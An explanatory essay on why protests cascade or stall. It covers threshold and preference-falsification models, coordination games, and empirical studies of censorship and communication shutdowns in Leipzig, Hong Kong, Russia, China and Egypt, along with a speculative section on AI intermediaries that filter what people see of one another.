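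The effect of a protest's turnout depends on how many people were expected. Suppose everyone believes that a city has 5,000 committed dissidents who would march under any circumstances. People learn nothing new from a march of 5,000. If 15,000 come, the other 10,000 must be people nobody had counted as dissidents, and bystanders may conclude that the government is worse, or less popular, than they had thought. If everyone had expected 50,000, the same turnout would be a disappointment.

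Lohmann argues that the marches undermined the government by making hidden information about it public. She also argues that they gradually died out because they had less and less left to reveal. Kuran's model gives no comparable reason for protest to fade after it succeeds. It is less clear how much a crowd could teach East Germans about a government they had lived under for forty years. They probably learned more about their neighbours, which is closer to Kuran's account.

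The marches did not depend on strong organisation either. Lohmann found that protest was stronger when it was less organised, and she points to the same pattern in Italy and West Germany, where the total number of protests peaked at the same time as the number of unorganised protests. A government that arrests organisers or blocks their messages may therefore fail to stop much of what brings a crowd together.

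### Did the marchers think they made a difference?

In November and December 1990, Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzigers to find out why people had marched. They also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups and another 19 residents. A large share of respondents believed that their own actions had political influence. Opp and his colleagues took this as an answer to Olson's free-rider problem, since people who overestimate their influence have a reason to take part.

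Lohmann praises the work but rejects the conclusion, because people can be right to believe that they matter. In her example, ten people live under a government that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 from its fall and lose between 0 and 1 by revolting, with every amount in that range equally likely. Each person knows his own loss but not the others'. A person's choice decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine revolt.

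Her calculation has three solutions. In the first, nobody takes part. In the second, people take part if their cost is below about 0.28, which is also the true probability that a given person's choice is decisive. In the third, the cut-off and the probability are both about 0.036. Overestimating one's influence does not reliably increase participation. If everyone does so by 10%, the cut-off rises from 0.28 to about 0.30 in the second solution but falls from 0.036 to about 0.032 in the third.

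The ten-person example shows that Opp's answer is not the only possible one, but the example is less convincing when applied to a city. In a crowd of 300,000, the chance that any one person decides the outcome is close to zero, so a marcher who believed he had tipped the balance was very probably wrong. Lohmann concedes that such enormous turnouts challenge theories of this kind.

Her complaint about the survey is stronger. Respondents answered a year after the protests succeeded, and they might have rated their influence much lower if the government had survived. Answers to such questions also change with the questions' wording and order, and respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately. If the survey is reliable, it is also a problem for Kuran's model, in which people never consider whether they will affect the outcome.

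### Governments that survived

The protesters won in Kuran's three revolutions and in the Leipzig marches, which weakens these cases as evidence. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that researchers usually study protest movements after they have become large and successful. A researcher who looks only at governments that fell may find hidden discontent and a growing crowd every time, but still won't know how often the same things happen under governments that survive.

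In the spring of 1989 huge crowds occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, and nobody there could have doubted that many others were discontented. In June the army shot its way into the centre of the city, and the Communist Party kept power. The Leipzig marches began less than four months later and could clearly have ended the same way, but the security forces there let the crowds pass.

Cascades can explain how a crowd grows quickly, but whether it brings down a government seems to depend heavily on whether soldiers will fire on it. Lohmann counts 500,000 people in the East German revolt of June 1953, more than marched in Leipzig at the peak of the 1989 protests. The authorities crushed the revolt by force. They admitted to 25 deaths, but archives opened after reunification suggest that hundreds may have died. By 1989, the reforms of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made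 protesting less risky.

Kuran's model can account for this because it gives soldiers extra weight. Kuran also cites Tullock's view that terribly inefficient governments, such as Albania's and North Korea's, survive as long as their rulers stay united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, and North Korea's are still in power. But a researcher who chooses the weights afterward can explain any outcome. A proper test would need estimates of people's thresholds and influence from before a revolution. Such estimates would also make revolutions easier to predict.

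The Arab Spring of 2011 offered a fairer comparison, because rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt but survived mass protest in Bahrain. These countries still differed in many ways besides their citizens' thresholds for joining a protest. Tom Slee, who criticizes cascade models in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), writes that they became one of the most influential approaches in the debate about the Arab Spring.

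Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can run the same contest several times. Centola et al. (2018) tested how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a social convention that a group had settled on. They placed 194 people in ten online communities (Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*). Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* reports that four dissenters changed nothing in one group of 20, while five converted everyone in another.

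So tipping points do occur, at least for conventions. The 25% figure probably doesn't apply to protests, though. Nobody in these groups risked prison, and members benefited from matching one another, whereas a protester may do better by staying home and letting others march.

### Does a bigger crowd always attract more people?

Threshold models assume that nobody stays away from a protest because too many others are coming. Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption in Hong Kong, where democrats marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China. The size of the march could matter a great deal. After about half a million people marched in 2003, the government withdrew a national security bill.

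A week before the 2016 march, the researchers emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to ask whether they planned to go, and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to go. Students earned a small bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth. On average they guessed 15.8%, close to the true figure of 17%, but individual guesses varied widely.

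The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. Those who had guessed too low learned that the march was more popular than they thought, and those who had guessed too high learned the opposite. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone. The table compares students who received the figure with similar students who did not.

| Original guess | Number of students | Average guess | Effect on expected turnout of other students | Effect on own turnout |
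|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 873 | About 8% | Rose | Fell |
| Above 17% | 361 | About 36% | Fell | Rose |

Students who learned that more of their fellow students planned to march became less likely to go themselves. A threshold model predicts the opposite, because such news should bring some people up to their thresholds and discourage nobody.

The study's design is unlikely to explain the result. If the figure had also made the cause look more worthwhile, or if students had wanted to please the researchers, news of high turnout should have made them more likely to attend. The students reported their own attendance, but the march was peaceful, and a separate test indicated that they hid their views only on political violence and answered honestly about other matters more sensitive than attendance, such as independence for Hong Kong.

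A more serious weakness is that only 3% of the 1,234 students marched, so the finding rests on the choices of about 37 people. The students also received the figure privately and could not know how many others had seen it. The experiment therefore did not test what people do when such a figure becomes common knowledge.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Some students may have been free-riding, staying home if enough others went. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And marching in a small crowd shows more commitment than marching in a large one. Among the marchers, those who had learned that the march would be smaller than they expected had friends with more extreme views than the others did.

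Other research suggests the opposite. Cantoni and colleagues cite studies in which an online social network raised protest turnout in Russia, mobile phones raised it in Africa, and Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did. None of these studies isolates the effect of expecting a larger crowd, because people may also find out through a phone or a friend where the protest is, or come to believe that things are worse than they thought.

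The Hong Kong result may also apply only to places like Hong Kong, where the march was part of a long-running movement and the law protected basic rights of association and expression. Cantoni and colleagues think the threshold assumption may hold better for a single confrontation in which either the dictator falls or the movement is crushed. This seems reasonable, because fear of being alone is a stronger motive where the punishment is worse. Leipzig doesn't clearly fit either case, though, because its marches were also regular, and no comparable experiment took place there. In a city with an established movement and a legal march, an organiser who publicly predicts a record turnout may lose some of the people she was counting on.

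## Can a cascade still start when someone controls what people see of one another?

People in a threshold model respond to the number of protesters they see, which may differ from the actual number. In Leipzig the two numbers were close because residents could see the crowd for themselves. If people hear about dissent mainly through AI intermediaries, whoever controls those systems can make the numbers differ more. Visibility is the fraction of actual dissent that other people see. A cascade depends on it because each person who joins has to raise the number others see enough to bring the next person to his threshold.

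### A filter in a society of ten

The earlier society of ten people has thresholds of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. These numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured thresholds this neatly in a real country. If a filter hides half of all dissent, Person 1 still protests alone, so turnout is 10%, but the others see only 5%. Person 2 needs to see 10% and stays at home. Everyone after her needs to see more, so the protest stalls.

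If the filter breaks down, person 2 sees the full 10% and joins, and the cascade runs on to person 9 as before.

| Visibility | Thresholds of persons 6 to 10 | Turnout at each step (%) | Final turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Full | 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90% |
| Full | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50% |

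Thresholds are the same in the first two rows, so the calm in the first row depended on the filter working without interruption. In the third row, persons 6 to 10 will now protest only if everybody else does, so even with full visibility, only persons 1 to 5 protest.

In Granovetter's equation, visibility *v* multiplies the turnout that people respond to, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*v* × *r*(*t*)]. The next person joins only if *v* is at least their threshold divided by the current turnout. In the example that ratio is 1 at every step up to person 9, so hiding even 1% of dissent would stop the protest. Real cascades are probably harder to stop. If persons 2 to 9 had thresholds half as high, from 5% to 40%, turnout would still reach 90% with half of dissent hidden, so the filter would have to hide more than half to stop the protest. A government therefore needs a stricter filter as its people grow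 angrier, but it cannot tell how strict by counting protesters.

Dissent can also stay hidden without a censor. Klein and Marx (2017), in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), simulated how people form beliefs about one another before a mass movement begins. People in low-mobility societies systematically underestimated the potential for change. The government's critics came to rate it higher than its supporters did, which should help a cascade start, since critics have to go first. A personalised feed that keeps showing someone the same few acquaintances might have an effect similar to that of low mobility, though the simulation did not test this.

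People could in principle find out what others really think by polling each other. Kuran thinks they rarely will, because a poll takes time and money and most of the benefit goes to others. AI agents could run such polls quickly and at very low cost, so they could make people's views easier to see as well as harder.

### Hidden dissent and removed dissent

Filtering what people see of one another hides dissent without reducing discontent. Someone who wants lasting calm would do better to remove the wish to dissent, since contented people will not protest even when nothing is hidden from them.

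However, a high threshold does not prove that the wish has gone. With the numbers used earlier for Kuran's model, a person's threshold is 1 − *x*, where *x* runs from 0 for full private agreement with the government to 1 for full agreement with the opposition. Person 6 has an *x* of 0.5 and a threshold of 50%. His threshold rises to 100% if he comes to agree with the government completely, or if his opinion stays the same and the government adds 2 to his reward for loyalty. He behaves identically in both cases, but if the government runs out of money for rewards, his threshold drops back to 50% only if he was bribed.

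Kuran's theory of sudden revolutions is about hidden dissent, but in *Private Truths, Public Lies* he also argued that dissent can disappear if people hide it for long enough. Someone who pretends to favour import quotas has to give reasons for them and keep quiet about the facts against them, so other people hear the reasons but not the objections. When most people do this, public knowledge becomes poorer. Eventually the generation that remembers the objections dies. Its children, who learned only what their parents felt safe to say, may sincerely support the quotas because they have never heard a good argument against them.

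Kuran thought this was most likely where people depend on others for their knowledge, no one still dissents openly, and the society is closed to outside influence. A worker can see on his payslip that his wage has fallen, whatever his AI assistant leaves out, but he has to rely on others to learn whether workers elsewhere have won higher wages by striking. So control over AI intermediaries would probably do more to remove people's ideas of what to do about their grievances than to remove the grievances themselves.

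Governments have also tried to change private preferences directly. Kuran describes how Iran's universities stayed closed for two years after the revolution while professors redesigned their courses to fit the new rulers' version of Islamic values. The rulers had reason to worry, because the crowds that brought down the Shah included communists, industrialists and many people who had done well under him.

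East Germany is some evidence that such efforts can fail. After forty years of communist schools and newspapers, hundreds of thousands of people still marched in Leipzig. But most East Germans could watch West German television, so their country did not meet Kuran's condition of being closed. Kuran suggested that television could change people's political preferences by showing them how other societies are governed. The case is therefore little evidence about a country where AI intermediaries also control what people see of the outside world.

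Hiding dissent is also faster than removing it. A filter works on the day someone switches it on, while forgetting may take a generation. If a filter fails after five years, most of the discontent it was hiding will probably become visible. After fifty years there may be less discontent left, and making protest safer would then achieve little. In one of Kuran's imaginary countries, for example, thresholds fall steeply, but open support for the opposition only rises from 0 to 5% because so few people privately favour it.

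### Why private confirmations may not be enough

People who are free to write to each other, but only privately, can still fail to act together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that even a long chain of "I know that you know that I know" can leave people in a very different position than if they had common knowledge.

His argument also works for an invented factory with a day shift and a night shift. A strike can succeed only if the company's warehouse is empty, and there is a 49% chance that it is. The day shift's organiser can see the warehouse, but the night shift's organiser cannot. If it is empty and both shifts strike, each gains 1. A shift that strikes alone, or while the warehouse is full, loses 2. A shift that stays at work gets 0. An organiser should therefore call a strike only if she is more than two-thirds sure that it will succeed.

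If the warehouse is empty, the day organiser's phone automatically sends a message. The night organiser's phone confirms it, the day organiser's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

| What the organiser knows | Most likely explanation | Its probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day: the warehouse is full | She has seen it | 100% | Work |
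| Night: no message came | The warehouse is full | 91% | Work |
| Day: she sent a message but got no reply | Her message went astray | 53% | Work |
| Night: he confirmed but heard nothing more | His confirmation went astray | 53% | Work |

In the third row, either the day organiser's message was lost, which has a 10% chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a 9% chance. The first is more likely, by 10 to 9, and would mean that the night organiser heard nothing and his shift is going to work. The chance that he will strike is therefore at most 47%, so the day organiser goes to work too. The night organiser in the fourth row can work this out. He thinks she is more likely than not to be in the third row's position, so he also goes to work. The same reasoning applies after every further confirmation, whether there have been five or five hundred. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of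 Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, two email users face odds of 51% to 49%, and the proof begins in the same way.

A more reliable network would not help. If only 1% of messages were lost, the exchange would last for about 100 messages on average instead of ten, but when a sender got no reply, it would still be slightly more likely that the message had been lost than that the reply had.

The organisers would do better without confirmations. If the phones could send only the first message, the day organiser would be 90% sure that it had arrived, so striking would be worth 0.7 to her on average. A night organiser who had received the message could then count on her to strike.

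Few real people would follow such a chain for more than a few steps, and those who stop early may well strike after two or three confirmations. The result also requires a fairly large penalty for acting alone. If the penalty for a lone strike were 0.5 instead of 2, an organiser would need to be only one-third sure, and a 47% chance would be enough. Private channels should therefore hold back cautious people more than militants.

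*The Electronic Mail Game* has only two players. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic message timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Five hundred workers spread over twenty group chats could be such a group, even if everyone in each chat sees the same messages.

Personalised AI channels add another doubt, because a receipt showing that a colleague's assistant has read a message does not show that the colleague has read it or seen the same words. If its operator allowed it, an AI system could remove most of this doubt by showing everyone the same message and a list of the people who have read it.

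### When people are unsure how strong the government is

Economists use models called global games to study situations in which each person has slightly different information about how hard it will be to win. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) gives currency attacks, bank runs and revolutions as examples. In each, the existing arrangement collapses if enough people attack it.

The workers in the earlier example will strike only if they are at least 75% sure of success. The employer gives in only if at least a share *θ* of the workforce strikes. If it is common knowledge that *θ* is 60%, either a full strike or no strike can sustain itself, as before.

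Now suppose that each worker has only his own, slightly wrong estimate of *θ*, and there is no public estimate. Under standard assumptions, only one pattern of behaviour can then sustain itself, in which each worker strikes if his estimate is below a certain cut-off.

To find the cut-off, take a worker whose estimate is exactly on it. He has no idea whether most of his colleagues' estimates are higher or lower than his, so he treats every turnout from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches *θ* is therefore 1 − *θ*. He needs this to be at least 75%, so the strike succeeds only if *θ* is 25% or less. If harsher punishment means workers need to be 83% sure, *θ* must be 17% or less.

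An employer who would give in if 60% of workers went on strike is therefore safe, even if every worker estimates that threshold at between 59% and 61% and knows that a full strike would win. The workers don't strike because each is unsure what the others will conclude from their own estimates.

Public information can remove much of this doubt. *Transparency Protest and Autocratic Instability* argues that published economic data can make mass protest possible under a dictatorship. Citizens learn from the data how the government is performing and what other citizens now believe.

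In simple global games, everyone decides at the same moment. These models help explain why the first large protest may never happen, but they cannot represent the thirteen Monday protests in Leipzig, when people could see one crowd before deciding whether to join the next.

### Can people allow for manipulation?

A censor gains more when people are unsure how much a filter hides than when they don't know it exists. If people know how much it hides, they can correct for it, and the filter has no effect. Suppose the ten people in the first example know that it hides exactly half of all dissent. Person 2 then doubles the 5% she sees and joins, and turnout reaches 90%. But if she thinks the filter is equally likely to hide half or nothing, her best estimate is 7.5%, which is too low for her to join, so she stays at home.

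The economist Chris Edmond models this uncertainty as a global game in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013). The government knows its own strength, while each citizen receives only a private, imprecise signal of it. At a cost, the government can bias all the signals to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know that it can do this and understand its motives, but they cannot see how much it has biased the signals. The paper's 2007 draft shows that the basic game has a unique equilibrium, meaning that only one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. Propaganda helps the government in that equilibrium if the signals are precise enough.

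A simplified example shows why rational citizens can be fooled. Suppose they revolt if they think the government's strength is below 45. A government with a strength of 60 has no need to lie, but one with a strength of 40 spends resources to look like 60. Citizens who see 60, and think the two cases equally likely, estimate 50 and stay at home. They have allowed for lying and are right on average, but the weaker government survives when it would otherwise have fallen. If every government exaggerated its strength by 20, citizens would subtract 20. As Edmond wrote in *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (2007), even rational citizens may not correctly infer how much manipulation has taken place.

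Edmond also finds, less intuitively, that a government is harder to overthrow if the number of signals stays the same and each becomes precise enough. Roughly, precise signals give citizens similar estimates of the government's strength, so the same manipulation misleads nearly all of them. If a government with a strength of 40 makes itself look like 60 and signals are off by at most 5 points, everyone sees a figure between 55 and 65. If errors are instead spread evenly up to 40 points either way, almost a third of citizens still see a figure below 45.

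Having more sources of information usually makes a government easier to overthrow, because each additional source gives citizens more information and gives the government something else to manipulate. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* makes an exception for strong economies of scale in information control, where manipulating many sources takes little more effort than manipulating a few.

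AI intermediaries could well create such economies of scale. A government that wants to slant twelve newspapers has to deal with twelve editors. If twelve news apps get their summaries from the same AI model, the government may need to pressure only one company. The number of independent model providers would then matter more than the number of apps.

AI also makes it practical to tell different people different things. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, the government's defender can commit in advance to any policy about who learns what. A programmed filter fits that assumption better than a minister who improvises each day. An AI system could tell some workers the true number of strikers needed and others a slightly higher number. Workers who heard the true number would still have to worry that their colleagues had heard the higher one.

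Theorists have not settled how useful manipulation is. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, ask whether hidden manipulation improves a government's chances of survival at all. Visible control can also backfire. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) gives the example of heavy policing, which may make citizens more aggressive by leading them to conclude that their leader fears collapse. Similarly, an AI assistant that suddenly refuses to discuss next Monday may draw attention to that day.

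Even a worker who sees through the manipulation will go to work if he thinks his colleagues believe their own assistants.

### What a sudden return would require

In the ten-person society, turnout jumped to 90% because the discontent had survived, person 1 was protesting where others could see him, the thresholds were low enough for each person to follow the one before, and the filter failed. A change in any of these would have changed the result.

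If person 1 had also been waiting for somebody else to start, nobody would have protested, even with full visibility. A false rumour that somebody was already protesting could then have started the cascade in his place. If harsher punishment had raised every threshold except person 1's by ten points, he would have protested alone, although everyone could see him.

A cascade can start from what people see in person as well as from messages. In Petrograd, food queues and a lockout put people on the street together, and no filter on their correspondence would have hidden them from one another. But visible unrest doesn't always reveal opposition. Kuran notes that the French police before 1789 tolerated street riots that stayed within limits, and the rioters respected those limits. Nobody could tell from watching these riots how many people would join a revolt if it became safe.

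A gap in control also has to last long enough. If each step of the cascade takes a day, turnout needs eight days to climb from 10% to 90%. If the filter returns after three days, when 40% are protesting, people see only 20%. Turnout falls to 30% and then settles at 20%. Even a turnout of 90% would eventually shrink to 20% if the government survived long enough to restore the filter and people went back to believing it. People who had stood in the crowd probably would not believe it, so a short gap may do more lasting damage to the government than it does in this example. Faster communication would help protesters by shortening each step from days to hours.

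Some gaps are accidental, but rulers also have a reason to leave one open. *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change* describes a trade-off in which free information helps a ruler find and address discontent but also helps citizens coordinate. Media freedom can stabilise a strong government that responds with well-targeted policies. A filter that hides people's discontent from one another will also hide much of it from the ruler, unless he has some other way to learn what they want.

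## Did control of earlier channels stop people from organising?

Long before AI assistants existed, people had to organise through channels that others controlled. Governments have censored newspapers, blocked websites and cut off telephones, and researchers have measured some of the effects. None of these studies involved an AI assistant, but they show how people respond when a channel opens, when censors quietly remove some of its content, and when it suddenly stops working.

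### What happened when people gained a new channel

In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary election set off protests in many cities at once. This gave researchers many cities to compare, whereas large protests usually happen in only one or two places. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied 625 cities to see whether protest was more common where more people used VK, Russia's most popular social network.

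Comparing cities directly could mislead, because people in some cities may be quicker both to join a network and to protest. The researchers addressed this by using a chance feature of how VK spread. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join. Those students drew in friends and relatives in their home cities. As a result, cities that had sent more students to the university while Durov studied there still had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students several years earlier or later had no such effect. VK use in 2011 also did not predict which cities had protested before VK existed.

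By this method, 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The 19% increase was small in absolute terms. Only about 0.4% of residents took part in cities that had protests, so 1,000 extra users meant roughly 50 extra protesters.

In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two of their control variables, the distances from each city to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the correct straight-line distances, the home towns of Durov's fellow students no longer predicted VK use. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem, that the two distances rise and fall almost exactly together, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. With driving distances instead,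 the effects returned, at 4.2 to 4.6 points and 17 to 19%.

This correction is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the problem. The estimate is also imprecise. In their main corrected version, the effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points. A plain comparison of cities, without the student data, gives about half a percentage point.

VK seems to have done more to help people coordinate than to turn them against the government. Where VK was more popular, the government's share of the vote was, if anything, higher. Official results from a fraudulent election are weak evidence of what people wanted, but a survey taken weeks earlier showed a similar pattern. In larger cities, protest was also weaker where users were split between VK and Facebook, even with the same total number of users. News of the fraud was widespread on both networks,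 so this difference suggests that people also needed to be on the same network to make plans.

VK use had no visible relation to protest until about a quarter of a city's population used the network, and the average city was at 15%. Threshold models predict a similar pattern, but their threshold is a number of protesters rather than a level of network use.

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa only during economic downturns. An earlier version of the paper describes the data on phone coverage and protests, which span the whole continent from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies extended coverage more slowly where lightning was frequent, because lightning damages their equipment. The researchers used this to separate the effect of phones from other differences between places. The effect estimated this way was, if anything, larger.

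Phones made people respond more strongly to a worsening economy and to their neighbours' participation in protests. Manacorda and Tesei attribute the first response to better information and the second to better coordination. People had the same phones in good times but less reason to protest, so a channel that makes organising easier does not by itself lead people to organise.

A government can also adapt to a new channel. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) warn in a later summary, *Social media and protest participation*, that their results may not hold elsewhere, because the Russian protests were unexpected and the government had no time to prepare. The government survived the protests, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. Durov left VK and Russia in 2014, saying he had refused to give data on Ukrainian protest groups to the security service.

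### What Chinese censors removed

China's government has had much longer to prepare. Besides blocking foreign sites and banned words, it makes Chinese internet companies remove posts by hand. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested whether the censors were trying to remove criticism of the state or posts that might lead people to act together, whatever those posts said about the state.

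In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The software could outpace the censors, who numbered up to 1,000 at a single site, because it downloaded posts automatically while they had to read posts themselves. The researchers collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, ranging from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

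Chinese censors concentrated on sudden surges of discussion about events that had brought people together or might do so. During those surges, they removed praise of the government as well as criticism. Even vitriolic criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be removed. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011, when posts about him surged and removals rose sharply.

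After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province spread a rumour that iodised salt would protect them from radiation, and many rushed to buy it. In one of the more surprising cases of censorship, censors removed many of these posts, even though they had nothing to do with the government and the shopping panic did not threaten the Communist Party. The panic did show, however, that a local rumour could send a crowd to the same places at the same time.

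A study of existing posts may miss people who kept quiet because they expected trouble. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote their own posts. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts, some for the government and some against it. Posts about protests and similar events were more likely to be censored whichever side they took, while criticism of leaders and policies usually stayed up. The researchers also set up their own Chinese social network and bought censorship software for it, which let them see how the filtering worked.

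Later researchers have questioned how tolerant the censors were. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky point out that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had invited public comment. When they accounted for this, the evidence that censors tolerated criticism became weaker. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with one by Tai, who argued in 2014 that the party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime".

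The two explanations overlap, since news that discredits the party could also bring people onto the streets. The 2011 data also come from before Xi Jinping became party leader in late 2012 and tightened control of the internet, so the old tolerance of criticism may no longer exist. The doubts are mostly about how much else the censors removed, and the experiment remains good evidence that they gave special attention to collective action.

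### Did removing those posts work?

Chinese censors tried to prevent collective action, but people could evidently still organise locally. King and colleagues cite an estimate by the sociologist Sun Liping that China had 180,000 "mass incidents", the official term for protests and similar disturbances, in 2010. Some scholars cited in the same paper think the government may even welcome small protests, because they help officials identify and deal with discontented communities.

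In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, to measure how much people in different cities communicated with each other. As Weibo grew, protests and strikes became more likely to spread between cities that it connected. Yet hardly any Weibo posts explicitly helped people organise.

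This suggests that removing calls to act is not enough to stop protests from spreading. The censors seem to have removed most of those calls, but news that people in one city had protested could still encourage people in another. To prevent this, censors would have to hide news of the protests too, which means removing far more posts.

China's filter also failed to prevent a larger wave of protest in November 2022. After a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, many Chinese blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims. Within days, crowds gathered in several cities, and many protesters held blank sheets of paper. Everyone had lived under the restrictions and knew that others had too, so they needed little help from social media to discover a shared grievance. The government dropped most restrictions in December, though the spread of the virus and the economic cost also gave it reason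 to.

The Communist Party still remained in power, and these protests did not grow into a lasting national movement. Censorship may be part of the reason, but so may arrests, economic growth and genuine support for the party. These causes are hard to separate because there is no otherwise identical country without censorship to compare with China.

Companies do not always filter as strictly as governments want. In *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China* (2018), Blake Miller examined leaked documents from Sina, the company that runs Weibo. He found that Sina disobeyed 16% of the government's censorship orders, apparently because it feared that stricter censorship would drive users to its competitor Tencent.

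### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, divides censorship into three methods in *Censored* (2018). Fear deters people from speaking or reading through threats of punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to get. Flooding buries information under other material.

A government that uses fear to deter people must make the threat known, which also reveals that the information matters and that somebody wants to hide it. Roberts argues that China therefore directs fear mainly at journalists, activists and other prominent people, and relies more on friction and flooding for everybody else. A reader who comes across a dead link or a slow page may blame the connection and do something else, so such obstacles can work even when they are easy to get round.

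The best-known evidence on flooding comes from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts analysed the emails in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017) and identified 43,797 posts written on the government's behalf, nearly all by government employees. They estimated from these that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year nationwide.

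These writers mostly praised the country, its history and its heroes, and avoided controversy, although many observers had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. Their posts came in bursts, some of them when protest seemed likely. Cheerful posts about something else could draw people's attention away from a grievance, whereas arguing would have kept it there.

The figure of 448 million is much less certain than the finding about content, because the study extrapolates it from one district to the whole of China. The study also does not measure how many people the posts distracted. It does show that a government was willing to pay for a very large amount of writing, which AI can now produce for far less.

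### Uncensored news that few people read

A filter may also survive because people don't try to get around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with about 1,800 university students in Beijing (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). They gave some students free access to software that bypasses the government's blocks, and tracked the students' reading and opinions for 18 months.

Access alone had almost no effect on what the students knew about politics. Nearly half of those who received the software did not use it, and very few of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They became better informed about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

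Their earlier lack of interest therefore was not due to a settled preference for official news. They seem to have underestimated what they were missing, much as people in Kuran's account may stop wanting change after growing up without hearing the arguments for it. But a few months of encouragement changed their habits, so the effect of years of censorship was not permanent, at least for well-educated young people in the capital.

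However, students who read the news passed some of it on to their roommates, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang's simulations suggest that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained uncensored access. The experiment measured intentions and opinions, and did not test whether better-informed students would join a protest.

### When a channel suddenly goes dead

On 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut almost all internet access and mobile phone service. Navid Hassanpour examined the result in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), using reports of where people gathered in Cairo each day. On the day of the shutdown, protests broke out in more parts of the city at once, which made them harder for the police to control.

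Hassanpour suggests several reasons. The shutdown disrupted the lives of people who had taken little interest in the protests and alerted them that something serious was happening. People who could not phone or go online had to go outside to find out more. Organisers who could no longer direct everyone to one square had to rely on local groups instead.

Protest might have spread on 28 January even with the network running. It was a Friday, and activists had already called for large protests after midday prayers, when men would be gathering at mosques all over the city. Still, cutting off communications did not stop Egyptians from organising when they had other places to meet. The government restored the internet on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

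China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Until then, people in mainland China had used it freely, mostly for non-political purposes. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked how these users responded in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Many stopped using Instagram, but the block also led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round the government's blocks by hiding what a user is connecting to.

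The same software gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. New users had wanted to see their friends' photographs, but they also joined Twitter and Facebook, read censored Wikipedia pages and followed Chinese political activists, which exposed them to political information they had not sought before.

This looks like the opposite of what happened in Beijing, where students ignored the same kind of software even though it was free. The reactions probably differed because Instagram users had lost something they used every day, while most of the students had never read foreign news and did not miss it. A government that wants to avoid such a reaction would do better to block a service before people depend on it, as China did with many foreign sites.

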